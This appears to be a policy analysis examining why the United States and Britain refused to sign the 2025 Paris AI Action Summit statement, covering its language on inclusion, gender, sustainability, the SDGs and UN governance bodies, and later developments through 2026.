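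The Statement calls for inclusive AI, but this is arguably different from what the administration opposed. Trump's DEI order covers hiring, training, contracts and preferences within the United States, whereas the Statement is mostly about poorer countries' access to AI and about who takes part in discussions of it. A government could abolish all its diversity offices and still want Kenya to have more computing power. The order supports this distinction to some extent. Trump told officials to end DEI programmes under any name, which made a programme's content matter more than its label. An official who judged the Paris text by its content would find little that resembled DEI.

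The counter-reply is that the administration was objecting to the words themselves. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, argued this in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. She was not surprised that the administration would refuse to sign a commitment to "inclusive, equitable and sustainable AI", given that "their version of free speech blacklists these terms". She added the word "equitable" herself. If she is right, the meaning of "inclusive" in the Statement had little to do with the objection.

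There is good evidence that parts of the US government did search for particular words. In the week before the summit, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, was checking its grants against Trump's orders. Scientific American's *Inside the NSF’s Effort to Scour Research Grants* reported on 3 February that the agency had flagged about 10,000 grants for review. One employee described seeing "women" and "people of colour" come up repeatedly on a spreadsheet. A public records request, MuckRock's *Documentation of keyword-based vetting process of active awards*, reproduces a list of keywords linked to the review. The list includes "inclusive" and "inequalities", along with words as general as "institutional" and "trauma". The University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026) describes later court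 documents in which several agencies disclosed the words they had used to target grants, with the NSF using the most.

After a keyword flagged a grant, two NSF staff members reviewed it for possible violations and could clear it. The NSF also needed a crude filter to review thousands of grants in a few days, whereas an American negotiator could read the short Paris Statement in full. The NSF's methods show what the administration was suspicious of, but they are weaker evidence of how its diplomats would treat a text they had read.

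The closest parallel to the US objection to the Paris statement is a UN General Assembly vote on 4 March, three weeks after the summit, on a proposal for an International Day of Hope. According to the United Nations' record of the meeting, *Education for Democracy, Agreement on Conservation of Marine Biological Diversity*, the American delegate objected to "references to diversity, equity and inclusion that conflict with US policies". The United States cast the only vote against, with 161 countries in favour and four abstaining. ProPublica later quoted the disputed wording. The two-page proposal called for economic growth to be "more inclusive, equitable and balanced" and referred favourably to "respect for diversity".

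Inclusive economic growth is a standard phrase in development policy, usually meaning growth whose benefits reach poor people. It has little to do with American workplace programmes, yet the delegate treated the Day of Hope text as a case of DEI. The difference in meaning would therefore not have protected the Paris Statement. The parallel is imperfect because the Day of Hope text also had "equitable", the third DEI term, which the Statement lacks. Its reference to respect for diversity is also closer to the American sense than the Statement's reference to the diversity of an AI ecosystem.

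American negotiators were not removing every such word, however. Lynch (2025) reported in *Scoop*, citing diplomatic sources, that in closed talks on UN peacekeeping the week after the Paris summit, the United States proposed deleting "some references to the words gender and inclusion" from an annual report, which implies that it could accept others. It also wanted to drop a passage welcoming efforts to recruit many more women as peacekeepers, an objection to the policy itself. The United States again addressed both language and policy at the General Assembly that November. In its *Explanation of Vote for UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolution* (2025), it asked the UN to avoid DEI "concepts and terminology" where they came at the expense of recognising hard work and individual achievement.

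This evidence makes it likely that the administration would have disliked the word "inclusive" in the Statement, whatever the signatories meant by it. Transformer wrote before the summit that the draft's focus on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" made an American signature doubtful. It listed "diversity" first, although the draft used the word only for the AI ecosystem and for languages. If a specialist publication could read the text that way, American officials could have too.

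It is less certain that the United States objected to the word "inclusive" during the negotiations. The most direct report, The Times's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, states that the administration opposed the language on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed for its removal, but does not say how the newspaper knew this. If the Americans did ask for its removal after the 30 January draft, the hosts refused. Headlines probably made the word seem more important than the evidence warranted. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, for instance, highlights the word in its title but reports that neither country had immediately explained its refusal.

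The weakest premise is that the word "inclusive" decided the matter. Even The Times lists "taking into account international frameworks" among the phrases Washington wanted to remove, and other reports mention the UN, the environment and multilateralism. Deleting "inclusive" everywhere would have left all of these in the text. Worldcrunch accepts that the wording did not match the administration's vocabulary but concludes that the problem is "the worldview" rather than the language.

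That contrast is slightly overstated, since the administration plainly saw certain words as signs of a worldview. But a different title would probably not have won American support. A government that dislikes only a phrase or two can say so and accept the rest. In an *Explanation of vote* to a UN disarmament committee later in 2025, the United States disassociated itself from text on gender and other subjects in 16 resolutions. This might have been harder in Paris, because one of the disputed words was in the title, but there is no report that Washington offered to sign with a reservation.

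### Gender equality

"Gender equality" has attracted much less comment than "inclusive", although it is closer to the American disputes. The phrase appears once, between human rights and linguistic diversity in a list of subjects for a "global reflection" on AI governance. The Statement does not commit the governments that backed it to any other action on gender equality.

In international texts, "gender equality" normally means equality between women and men, which the Trump administration said it supported. Signing the Statement would probably not have broken the letter of Trump's order on sex, since listing gender equality as a topic does not administer or enforce any distinction between the sexes. But American diplomats came to treat the word "gender" as a problem in itself. ProPublica counted at least six speeches at the UN in which they denounced "gender ideology" or promoted the administration's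 definitions of men and women. At a meeting on chemical pollution in June 2025, an American delegate said that her country had a "national position" on the word. Negotiators there left two alternatives in the draft, "gender equality and equity" and "equality between men and women".

The hosts in Paris could have made a similar substitution without changing what most signatories understood by the passage, but there is no report that the United States asked for one. The United States had accepted wording on gender diversity in the Seoul texts of 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The Paris statement includes "gender equality", which is at odds with the Trump administration's preferred vocabulary, but nobody has reported that the United States objected to the term there. An American objection to "inclusive" has been reported, although the meaning of that word conflicts much less with American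 policy.

### Britain and the language of inclusion

There is no record of Britain objecting to the statement's language on inclusion, diversity or gender. The prime minister's spokesman and the ministers who repeated the official complaints did not mention these subjects. Reuters's source said Britain could not change some of the language, but nobody has identified which language.

Britain had endorsed much stronger language on the subject days earlier. On 7 February, at the UNICEF meeting where the United States forced its vote, Germany spoke for a group that included Britain and France. In the *Joint Closing Statement Delivered on Behalf of 25 Delegations* (2025), the group asked UNICEF to keep working towards gender equality and "to promote and protect diversity, equality and inclusion, in all its forms". UNICEF's list of speeches confirms that Britain belonged to the group.

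Britain would be unlikely to have joined the New York statement on children's welfare if it objected to the word "inclusive" on principle, although governments do not always coordinate what their diplomats say in New York with what their technology ministers negotiate in Paris. If Britain did refuse to sign the Paris statement because of this language, the most likely reason is that the United States disliked it, but there is no direct evidence of that.

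## Sustainability, energy and the Sustainable Development Goals

Press reports of American unease about the Paris Statement mentioned "sustainable" alongside "inclusive", the other adjective in the title. "Sustainable" appears seven times, counting the title, and refers in some places to the environment and in others to economic growth or the development of poorer countries. The Trump administration was hostile to some of these ideas but not others, so an American objection to the word could have meant several things.

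### What "sustainable" refers to

The economic use of "sustainable" is the easiest to interpret. One priority in paragraph 3 is AI that "delivers opportunity for sustainable growth", in a line about work and labour markets. "Sustainable" most likely means lasting here, and neither government had any obvious reason to oppose that.

The Statement uses "sustainable" in the developmental sense when it refers to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in paragraph 1 and lists "sustainable development" among the governance subjects in paragraph 4. The SDGs also call for urgent action on climate change, as an Associated Press report in Newsday notes, so a government that signed the Statement would have indirectly supported climate action.

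"Sustainable" most clearly has an environmental meaning in the passage on energy, which mentions "sustainable AI systems (hardware, infrastructure, models)". The priority of "making AI sustainable for people and the planet" is broader, since it includes people. In a presentation by the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which the French government launched at the summit, the organisers divided the subject into environmental impact (climate change, biodiversity, and energy and water use) and social responsibility (companies' commitments to trustworthy AI at work). The word probably has this broad meaning too in the statement's title and in the last words of paragraph 6, "a sustainable and inclusive AI".

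An American official who disliked the phrase "sustainable AI" could have been thinking of the environment, the UN's goals or both.

### The Paris Pact for People and the Planet

The signatories describe their priorities as "in line with the Paris Pact for People and the Planet". This Pact is separate from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. World leaders set up the Pact in June 2023 at a summit on development finance that Emmanuel Macron hosted. According to its *4P Progress Report* (2024), the Pact aims to reform international finance and help close the funding gap for the SDGs, which had reached $4.2 trillion a year. The OECD hosts its small secretariat.

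The Pact's members accept four principles:

- no country should have to choose between fighting poverty and saving the planet;
- every country adopts its own "transition strategy";
- vulnerable economies need more money;
- the international financial system must become more efficient, with a larger role for private capital.

The Statement repeats only the principle about transition strategies, and shortens it. In the version on the website of the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, each country considers its needs and constraints "when it comes to achieving the Paris Agreement targets". In the Statement, countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies", and the signatories do not explain what the transition is towards. eTrade for all took the phrase as support for national sovereignty over AI. That is a fair reading of the words alone, but their origin suggests a transition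 to a low-carbon economy. The hosts may have shortened the principle for convenience, or to keep the climate treaty out of a text they still hoped the United States would sign.

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom was among the Pact's 52 supporting countries in April 2024, and neither seems to have joined before the AI summit. But both had worked with it. They joined France and four other countries in asking lenders to adopt clauses that suspend debt repayments after severe natural disasters, and the United Kingdom co-chaired work on biodiversity credits with France. The Pact has since signed the UK government's *Global Partnerships Compact*, which suggests that the UK government does not object to the Pact.

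Signing the Statement would have meant aligning with a pact that the two governments had not joined. Australia, Canada, China and Japan were not on the Pact's list either, but they signed. The Pact did, however, fit poorly with the Trump administration's policies. One of its working groups is studying new taxes to pay for development, including levies on shipping, aviation and fossil fuels and an international carbon price. American officials would have found more to dislike in the Pact than in the Statement's own wording on energy, but there is no report that anyone in Washington looked up the reference, or that either government asked the hosts to remove it.

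### What the energy passage commits anyone to

The passage on energy consists of two sentences in paragraph 3. In the first, the signatories record that they "have discussed" AI and energy, for the first time at a summit. In the second, they list what the discussion led to:

- sharing knowledge, in order "to foster investments for sustainable AI systems";
- promoting an international discussion on AI and the environment;
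- welcoming an observatory on the energy impact of AI, with the International Energy Agency;
- showcasing "energy-friendly" AI innovation.

The passage does not oblige a government to do anything. It is in the past tense, whereas in paragraph 5 the signatories promise that they "will keep addressing" risks to information integrity. To "welcome" an observatory is to approve of it without promising money or data. At most, other governments might expect a signatory to join further talks.

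The passage sets no limit on energy use and no deadline, and it does not require governments or companies to report anything. The words "climate", "carbon", "emissions" and "water" do not appear in the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Statement. The only explicit mention of the environment is in the line about an international discussion.

These omissions may have been concessions to Washington, but France had its own reasons to prefer discussing energy. eTrade for all sees "French handwriting" in the phrase about energy-friendly AI, because France has a large nuclear industry and can offer data centres low-carbon electricity.

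The hosts also pursued their environmental aims outside the closing text. Agnès Pannier-Runacher, the French minister for ecological transition, called the summit a turning point because it put the green transition "at the core of the discussions". The closing text's two sentences on the subject hardly match that description, but on the same day her ministry launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which used much stronger language. According to the coalition's presentation, the summit's work on sustainability would take different forms, with practical commitments only "where consensus is more robust". This implies that the organisers did not expect enough agreement on the environment to include commitments in a text for every government.

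### The energy observatory

The observatory is the most concrete item in the passage, and it was later set up. The IEA, an intergovernmental body that collects energy data and advises governments, announced it at the summit, where the agency's head, Fatih Birol, spoke to an audience that included JD Vance. He mainly argued that AI needs a great deal of electricity and that many planned data centres could be delayed or cancelled unless governments and companies built the power infrastructure to supply them. He promised to launch the observatory on 10 April 2025, alongside a special report.

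The report, published in April, projected that electricity demand from data centres built for AI would more than quadruple by 2030. The IEA launched the observatory in June. It is a website with interactive data on data centres' electricity use by region and 20 case studies of AI in the energy sector. According to the IEA's launch announcement, the case studies include heating systems in Stockholm schools and steel and cement plants in Czechia, Spain and the United States. The agency wanted the data to inform national and international policy, including talks between governments and industry under Canada's G7 presidency.

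The United States and the United Kingdom are members of the IEA, so they could use its observatory whether or not they signed the Paris statement. The agency does not use the observatory to set limits or judge whether countries are doing enough. Birol presented the project mainly as a way to get enough power built, which the Trump administration also wanted. A government could still object that the data would later support calls for regulation.

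### American climate and energy policy before the summit

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (2025), he told his ambassador to the UN to give notice immediately and declared that the United States would treat its withdrawal as effective at once. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that withdrawal took a year under the treaty's terms, so the country was still formally a party when the AI summit met.

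In the order, Trump withdrew the United States from any "agreement, pact, accord, or similar commitment" made under the UN's climate convention. The withdrawal did not cover the Statement or the Paris Pact, since governments made neither under that convention. He also cancelled the American plan for international climate finance, complaining that environmental agreements sent taxpayers' money to countries that did not need or deserve it. That complaint applies far more to the Paris Pact, whose members want more money for vulnerable economies, than to the Statement's energy passage, which involves no money.

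In the most relevant but less well-known instruction, Trump told departments that plan or coordinate international energy agreements to put efficiency, American prosperity, consumer choice and "fiscal restraint" first whenever they dealt with other countries on energy policy. Those dealings could well include a summit text with a passage on energy. But an American negotiator could have argued that the passage met this standard because it cost nothing and encouraged investment.

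In further orders, Trump declared a national energy emergency, rescinded Biden-era climate policies and encouraged energy production on federal lands and waters, according to the trade publication ESG Dive. These orders dealt with domestic supply, and nothing in the Statement opposes more drilling or favours one energy source over another.

The administration's policies therefore conflicted with the Statement's environmental subject more than with any commitment in it. Trump had not forbidden diplomats to discuss AI and the environment, and in his climate order he even claimed "a leadership role in global efforts to protect the environment" for the United States. But two days after the order, Marco Rubio announced that the State Department would drop climate as a priority. The reported American demand that the text leave out AI's environmental impacts fits that announcement. If the report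 is accurate, the administration would not have welcomed even a line about holding a discussion.

### The American rejection of the SDGs

The clearest conflict between the Statement and American policy concerns the SDGs, but the American position became public only after the summit. On 4 March 2025, Edward Heartney of the US mission to the UN told the General Assembly that his country "rejects and denounces" the goals and the 2030 Agenda, the UN plan that contains them. *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena* (Besheer, 2025) also quotes him as saying that the United States "will no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course".

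The UN General Assembly's resolution on an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda. The voting record, *International Day of Peaceful Coexistence* (2025), shows 162 countries in favour, two abstaining and three against: the United States, Israel and Argentina.

Heartney's reasons would also apply to the Paris text. He described the SDGs as a programme of "soft global governance" inconsistent with American sovereignty, and complained that gender and "climate ideology" pervaded them. The Paris signatories had gone further than reaffirming the SDGs by presenting progress towards them as a purpose of the summit's work. The United States could hardly have signed that sentence after 4 March.

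It is less certain whether the United States could have signed the statement on 11 February. Barack Obama had committed the country to the goals in 2015. The first Trump administration ignored them without disavowing them, according to the AP report in Newsday, and Joe Biden renewed American support. Guillaume Lafortune and Jeffrey Sachs, who lead a UN-backed network that promotes the SDGs, are more critical of the earlier record, noting that 190 of the UN's 193 members had submitted voluntary reviews of their progress and the United States had not. They too say that American neglect became open opposition in March 2025.

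Heartney's explanation suggests that the view predated the announcement. He argued that the goals "lost at the ballot box" in November 2024, so officials may already have held it when the hosts were settling the Paris text. The reported American condition that the text not mention the UN would also have covered the SDGs, since they are UN goals. But none of the press accounts of the Paris talks mentions an American objection to the SDGs by name. The SDGs are a likely source of American discomfort, but the evidence for this is mostly what American diplomats did afterwards.

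The United States did not block every text that mentioned the SDGs, even on 4 March. The General Assembly also approved a regional SDG centre in Kazakhstan that day without a vote, according to the United Nations' meeting record. The American delegate let the resolution through, though he complained afterwards that Kazakhstan did not need the SDGs to prosper. In Paris, a government had to add its name to a list of supporters, so an administration willing to tolerate a reference to the SDGs might still have refused to endorse one.

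The American position later hardened. In the disarmament committee's debates that autumn, the United States rejected "all references to SDGs".

### Britain and the Coalition for Sustainable AI

Environmental wording is an unlikely reason for Britain's refusal to sign, because Britain supported a new coalition for sustainable AI at around the time of the summit. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), a press release dated 11 February, lists the United Kingdom among ten governments supporting the coalition. The ministry updated the page ten days later and could have added names then, but Climate Action reported British support on 13 February, so Britain joined no more than two days after the launch. The Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* also lists Britain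 as a participant. The coalition is presumably the sustainability agreement that Feryal Clark mentioned to Parliament in March.

The coalition is a loose arrangement. Companies, associations and research institutions join as members and governments as supporters, by filling in an online form or sending an email. They have no legal duties and do not automatically endorse the projects that the coalition lists. They do, however, endorse a one-page "Shared Vision", which is much more explicit about the environment than the Statement:

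| Subject | Paris Statement | Shared Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | No mention | AI can help reach net zero emissions, but its own footprint could undermine climate goals |
| SDGs | Progress towards the goals in general | Progress towards the goals, especially those on climate and the environment |
| Measuring AI's impact | An observatory on energy | Standard methods, covering everything from mining to electronic waste |
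| Reporting by companies | None | Mechanisms for companies to disclose the environmental impact of their products |
| Deadlines | None | None |

Members and supporters also accept that developers should respect "the ecological limits of our planet". It would be odd for a government to endorse all this and then reject the Statement over a discussion on AI and the environment, or over the SDGs, which are in the first sentence of the Shared Vision. A government may be more cautious about a leaders' text than about a small coalition run by a French ministry, but Britain's official complaints were about governance and national security, and none of its ministers suggested that the environmental wording went too far.

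The United States did not join the Coalition for Sustainable AI. It is also missing from the coalition's later list, *Members & Supporters*, which still includes Britain and has grown to 14 governments, with India and Italy among the additions. Several American companies joined at the start, including AMD, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, so parts of the industry were comfortable with the language. The American government's absence is weak evidence about why it refused the Statement, because the coalition's supporters endorse net zero, climate goals and corporate disclosure, all of which the hosts had kept out of the Statement.

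## International governance and the role of the United Nations

The word "multilateral" appears only once in the Paris Statement, at the start of paragraph 3, where the signatories acknowledge "existing multilateral initiatives on AI" and list them. An official told the Financial Times that multilateralism put the United States off. If so, the objection may have been to this list, to the priority on "coordination in international governance", to the call for AI "taking into account international frameworks", or to a sentence in paragraph 4 about two new UN bodies.

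### The initiatives on the list

The nine entries differ widely in legal force. Both governments had accepted most of them by February 2025:

| Entry in paragraph 3 | What it is | American and British position in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Non-binding texts, including one from March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI and a later one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity | Both had joined the consensus |
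| Global Digital Compact | Non-binding UN agreement of September 2024 on digital cooperation | Both had joined the consensus |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Non-binding ethical standard of 2021 | Britain had adopted it; the United States was outside UNESCO at the time |
| African Union strategy | African governments' AI plan of 2024 | Neither is a member |
| Work of the OECD | Chiefly its AI principles of 2019 | Both had adopted them |
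| Work of the Council of Europe | Chiefly a treaty on AI and human rights, binding on countries that ratify it | Both had signed; neither had ratified |
| Work of the European Union | Chiefly the AI Act, which is binding law in the EU | Neither is a member |
| G7, including the Hiroshima AI Process | Voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers | Both had taken part |
| G20 | Voluntary AI principles based on the OECD's | Both are members |

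The United States had led the March 2024 resolution, and China led the one on capacity building. The first Trump administration backed the OECD principles in 2019. It would therefore have been strange for the United States to refuse to acknowledge that these initiatives exist, although a new government may not want to praise its predecessor's diplomacy.

The content of the UNESCO Recommendation would have troubled the Trump administration more than that of any other entry. It recommends that governments protect human rights, keep humans in control of AI systems and assess the systems' ethical effects, and it has separate chapters on gender and the environment. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also helps governments assess how ready they are to apply it. The Maldives, for instance, has completed this assessment.

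The EU's work is the other awkward entry for Washington, because Vance spent part of his summit speech attacking European technology law. A hostile reader could take the list as praise for the EU's AI Act, although the signatories name the EU alongside the African Union and the G20 without ranking them. Acknowledging a foreign law also does not mean agreeing to follow it.

### What the verbs commit a signatory to

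The signatories "acknowledge" the nine initiatives, which means they recognise that the initiatives exist, perhaps with some respect. They do not say that they will apply any of them.

"Take note" is weaker still, because the General Assembly decided in 2001 that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval in Assembly texts. The Statement's version, in paragraph 4, is "We take notes of efforts and discussions related to international fora", which is ungrammatical and doesn't name any forum.

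"Taking into account international frameworks" is slightly more demanding, since a government has to consider the frameworks before it departs from them. The Times reported that Washington wanted this phrase removed. In paragraph 1, the signatories use a stronger phrase, describing the summit's "policy standards" as "in line with international frameworks", which suggests conformity. None of the press accounts mentions an American objection to that line. Either the negotiators worried about frameworks in general and The Times quoted one example, or the negotiators gave little thought to the difference between the two phrases.

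"Reaffirm" is the most important verb in these passages. In the Prime Minister of Canada's copy, participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A government that reaffirms a promise takes on no new commitment but confirms that the old one still binds it politically. This was easy for most signatories, because they had accepted the Global Digital Compact five months earlier. It would have been harder for the Trump administration, because Joe Biden's government had made the promise and an American signature in Paris would have renewed it in Trump's name.

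The sentence also has "participants" as the subject of "reaffirm", which is odd because the signatories write "we" elsewhere. Paragraph 1 defines the participants as everyone at the summit, including companies and campaign groups. Read literally, the sentence therefore attributes a commitment to the United States whether it signed or not. The drafters probably meant only the governments backing the text.

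### A text full of UN references that gives the UN no power

The UN appears throughout the Statement. Besides the two new bodies, the signatories mention the SDGs, the General Assembly, the Compact (twice), UNESCO (twice) and the AI for Good summit, which a UN agency runs. eTrade for all concluded that the summit had reinforced the UN's role while the organisation was under severe attack.

The statement gives the UN standing in AI governance, but no money, no authority over companies and no right to inspect anything. According to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025), the Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year, and its main task is to facilitate discussion. The Panel is a group of 40 experts who summarise existing research in an annual report, much as the UN's climate panel does. Neither body existed when the statement was issued in February 2025.

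The same sentence ends with the most ambitious commitment, "to align on-going governance efforts, ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication". The signatories do not say who would decide which efforts overlap and which should give way. They also name no body to carry out the priority on "coordination in international governance".

Paragraph 4 includes human rights law and humanitarian law as subjects for a "global reflection". Both countries already had treaty obligations in these fields, and the Statement adds none. The US outlook does differ, though. When White House adviser Michael Kratsios described the standards for AI in national security to the UN Security Council in September 2025, he referred to privacy and civil liberties protections "found in the laws of the United States" but did not mention international law.

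### The American case against such language

Only one of the main American documents on international bodies predates the Statement. On 4 February 2025, a week before the release, Trump signed an order that ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council. It also gave the secretary of state 180 days to review every intergovernmental organisation and treaty the United States had joined and identify those contrary to American interests. The order required a faster review of UNESCO.

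The order did not mention AI, and the unfinished review did not prevent the United States from signing. But signing would have been awkward for American negotiators, because the statement promised two more UN bodies and acknowledged a UNESCO standard while their government was still deciding whether to stay in UNESCO.

America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 after the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement, complained that too many international bodies had favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance technology. The plan told American officials to argue harder inside those bodies, which it did not propose to leave, and supported work among like-minded countries.

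Kratsios went further at the Security Council on 24 September. The UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an unofficial transcript, quotes him as rejecting all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control in global governance of AI", and the UN's press summary has the same words. But the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* and NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* both print "centralized control and global governance". The difference matters because "in" limits his objection to one way of organising global governance, whereas "and" extends it to global governance as a whole. He made his position clear in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, where AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying "We totally reject global governance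 of AI".

These statements support a more serious argument than a general dislike of the UN. AI will decide much of the economic and strategic competition of this century, so a government should not share decisions about it with a body where its rivals have an equal vote and its own citizens have none. Central rules also favour whoever controls the body that sets them. Kratsios warned that broad overregulation "incentivizes centralization" and makes it more likely that governments will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". International negotiation is also slow. In Geneva in July 2026, his adviser Katie Strickland argued that industry knows where AI is heading and government does not, so only voluntary cooperation is agile enough to keep AI secure. By that reasoning, an assembly of 193 governments would be even less able to keep up than a single government.

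A defender of the refusal could add that diplomats build on non-binding wording, so a government that wants to stop this has to object early, while the text still contains very little to object to. The Compact's promise became a line in the Paris Statement, then a General Assembly resolution, then a panel that publishes reports.

This last point is the best answer to the objection that refusing a text with no legal force is absurd. It is weaker evidence that the process was heading towards central control, because coordination implies that several bodies will continue to exist, which is roughly the opposite of centralisation. The Dialogue also cannot adopt rules, and the Panel's co-chairs have declined even to recommend policies.

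The United States does support some non-binding declarations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it launched a declaration on supply chains for chips and AI in December 2025 and signed a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries in June 2026. It convened both efforts itself. So it seems to object more to who convenes such a process, and on what terms, than to international texts in general.

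The American position is also open to objection on strategic grounds. China told the Security Council that it supported a central role for the UN in AI governance. In July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. If the United States is worried about Chinese influence over international standards, staying out of international discussions is a doubtful remedy, and the AI Action Plan did not recommend it.

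Hostility to UN language is a fairly well supported explanation for the American refusal in Paris. The statement contained such language, the February order had already shown distrust of international organisations, and the press reported an objection to mentions of the UN before the release. Torchio also writes that the American delegation objected to "a role for the UN", but gives no source and may have relied on the same press report. The fiercest American statements came too late to count as evidence of motive, but they show that Washington later rejected the two bodies that the Paris signatories had promised to create.

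### The Panel and the Dialogue up to late 2026

The American position did not harden steadily. On 26 August 2025, six months after Paris, the General Assembly set up both bodies by consensus, meaning that no country asked for a vote. The United States was willing to ask for one that day. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

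The United States refused to reaffirm a promise in February, then let the General Assembly carry it out in August. It may have been willing to tolerate a text but not to endorse one, as with the resolution on an SDG centre in Kazakhstan. The two bodies may also have mattered less to Washington in 2025 than they did later, in which case they are unlikely to have been the main reason for the refusal in Paris.

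The tolerance did not last. At the UN's meetings on AI that September, the United States "was alone in pushing back", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. When the General Assembly met to appoint the Panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The UN's account of the meeting gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 members had come from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies.

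The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine strategic competition. She objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which might mean that a different one would be acceptable, though she did not describe it. Her suggestion that the Panel would regulate is hard to reconcile with its mandate, which is to assess evidence.

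Ukraine's complaint was different. It supported the Panel but objected to a Russian nominee who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank. This is an example of a problem that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* treats as decisive for the Panel's future. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article and once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that scientific panels lose authority when they fail to balance independence from governments with acceptance by those governments.

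The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes its central problem as policymakers needing scientific evidence to govern AI when it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The report also contains figures on the concentration of computing power. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

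The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The United States took part, but it sent Strickland, a senior adviser, while many countries sent ministers. Her speech, transcribed in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, was milder than anything Kratsios had said. She talked about adoption, public trust and voluntary cooperation with industry, and did not attack global governance or the Panel. The United States had voted against the Panel in February and complained about the Dialogue, then used the Dialogue in July to promote American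 technology.

Participants in a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the session as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, but some found it abstract. Participants also pointed out that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, planned for New York in May 2027, while members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve until February 2029. The Panel has kept working, and it announced its first thematic brief in a press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

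### What Britain could have meant by "practical clarity"

Britain's complaint that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" could mean that the text leaves unclear which body should do what, gives the UN too large a role, or commits governments to too little. The best way to judge which reading is right is to look at what Britain accepted before and after the Paris summit.

Britain's record gives little support to the idea that it objected to the UN's role. Keir Starmer's government joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the Statement's sentence on the two bodies only repeats that commitment. Britain did not block the creation of the bodies in August 2025. Accounts of the February 2026 vote do not list Britain's vote, but it was not among the four countries that opposed the appointments or abstained. The Associated Press reported in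 Newsday that American allies in Europe and elsewhere voted in favour.

Britain has been polite but unenthusiastic about the new bodies. In his September 2025 speech to the Security Council, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy welcomed the UN's work on military AI but did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue. He praised Britain's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science with a secretariat in Britain.

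In the House of Lords on 23 June 2026, a bishop asked whether the government would press for common standards on labelling AI-generated content at the coming session in Geneva. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, replied that Britain would use such dialogues, including with the UN, to share its best practice, so that global standards could follow the British approach. She seemed to regard the UN as one useful forum among several, unlike the United States, which views it as a threat.

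The statement's frequent references to the UN may still have looked to British officials like a step towards ending the summit series their government had founded, though no British source has said so. CSIS reported after Paris that some European officials were considering asking for no more summits and relying on existing commitments such as the Compact and the Panel.

Britain may have wanted firmer commitments, which would fit its complaint about national security, since both imply that it wanted more than the text contained. But Britain has not pushed for binding international rules. It signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024 and had still not ratified it in June 2026, when Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in the House of Lords when it would do so and whether it was time to champion binding obligations. Baroness Lloyd gave no date and stressed that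 the treaty was flexible and created no new human rights obligations. If Britain found the Paris text too weak, it presumably wanted practical arrangements for something like testing AI models rather than law.

The words "practical clarity" best suit the remaining issue, the division of labour. The signatories list nine sets of initiatives, promise two more bodies and call for less duplication, but they do not explain how these relate to one another. The released text omits a sentence about mapping existing governance that was in the version the EU approved. Britain had a particular reason to care, because the International AI Safety Report already did much of what the UN's Panel was going to do. Bengio chaired the Report before he became the Panel's co-chair. The Statement does not mention the Report or explain how the Panel would relate to it.

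Britain's behaviour a year later supports the same conclusion. After the vote in February 2026, its delegate urged the Panel's new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Britain was content for the Panel to exist and was asking for practical clarity in almost the ordinary sense of the words.

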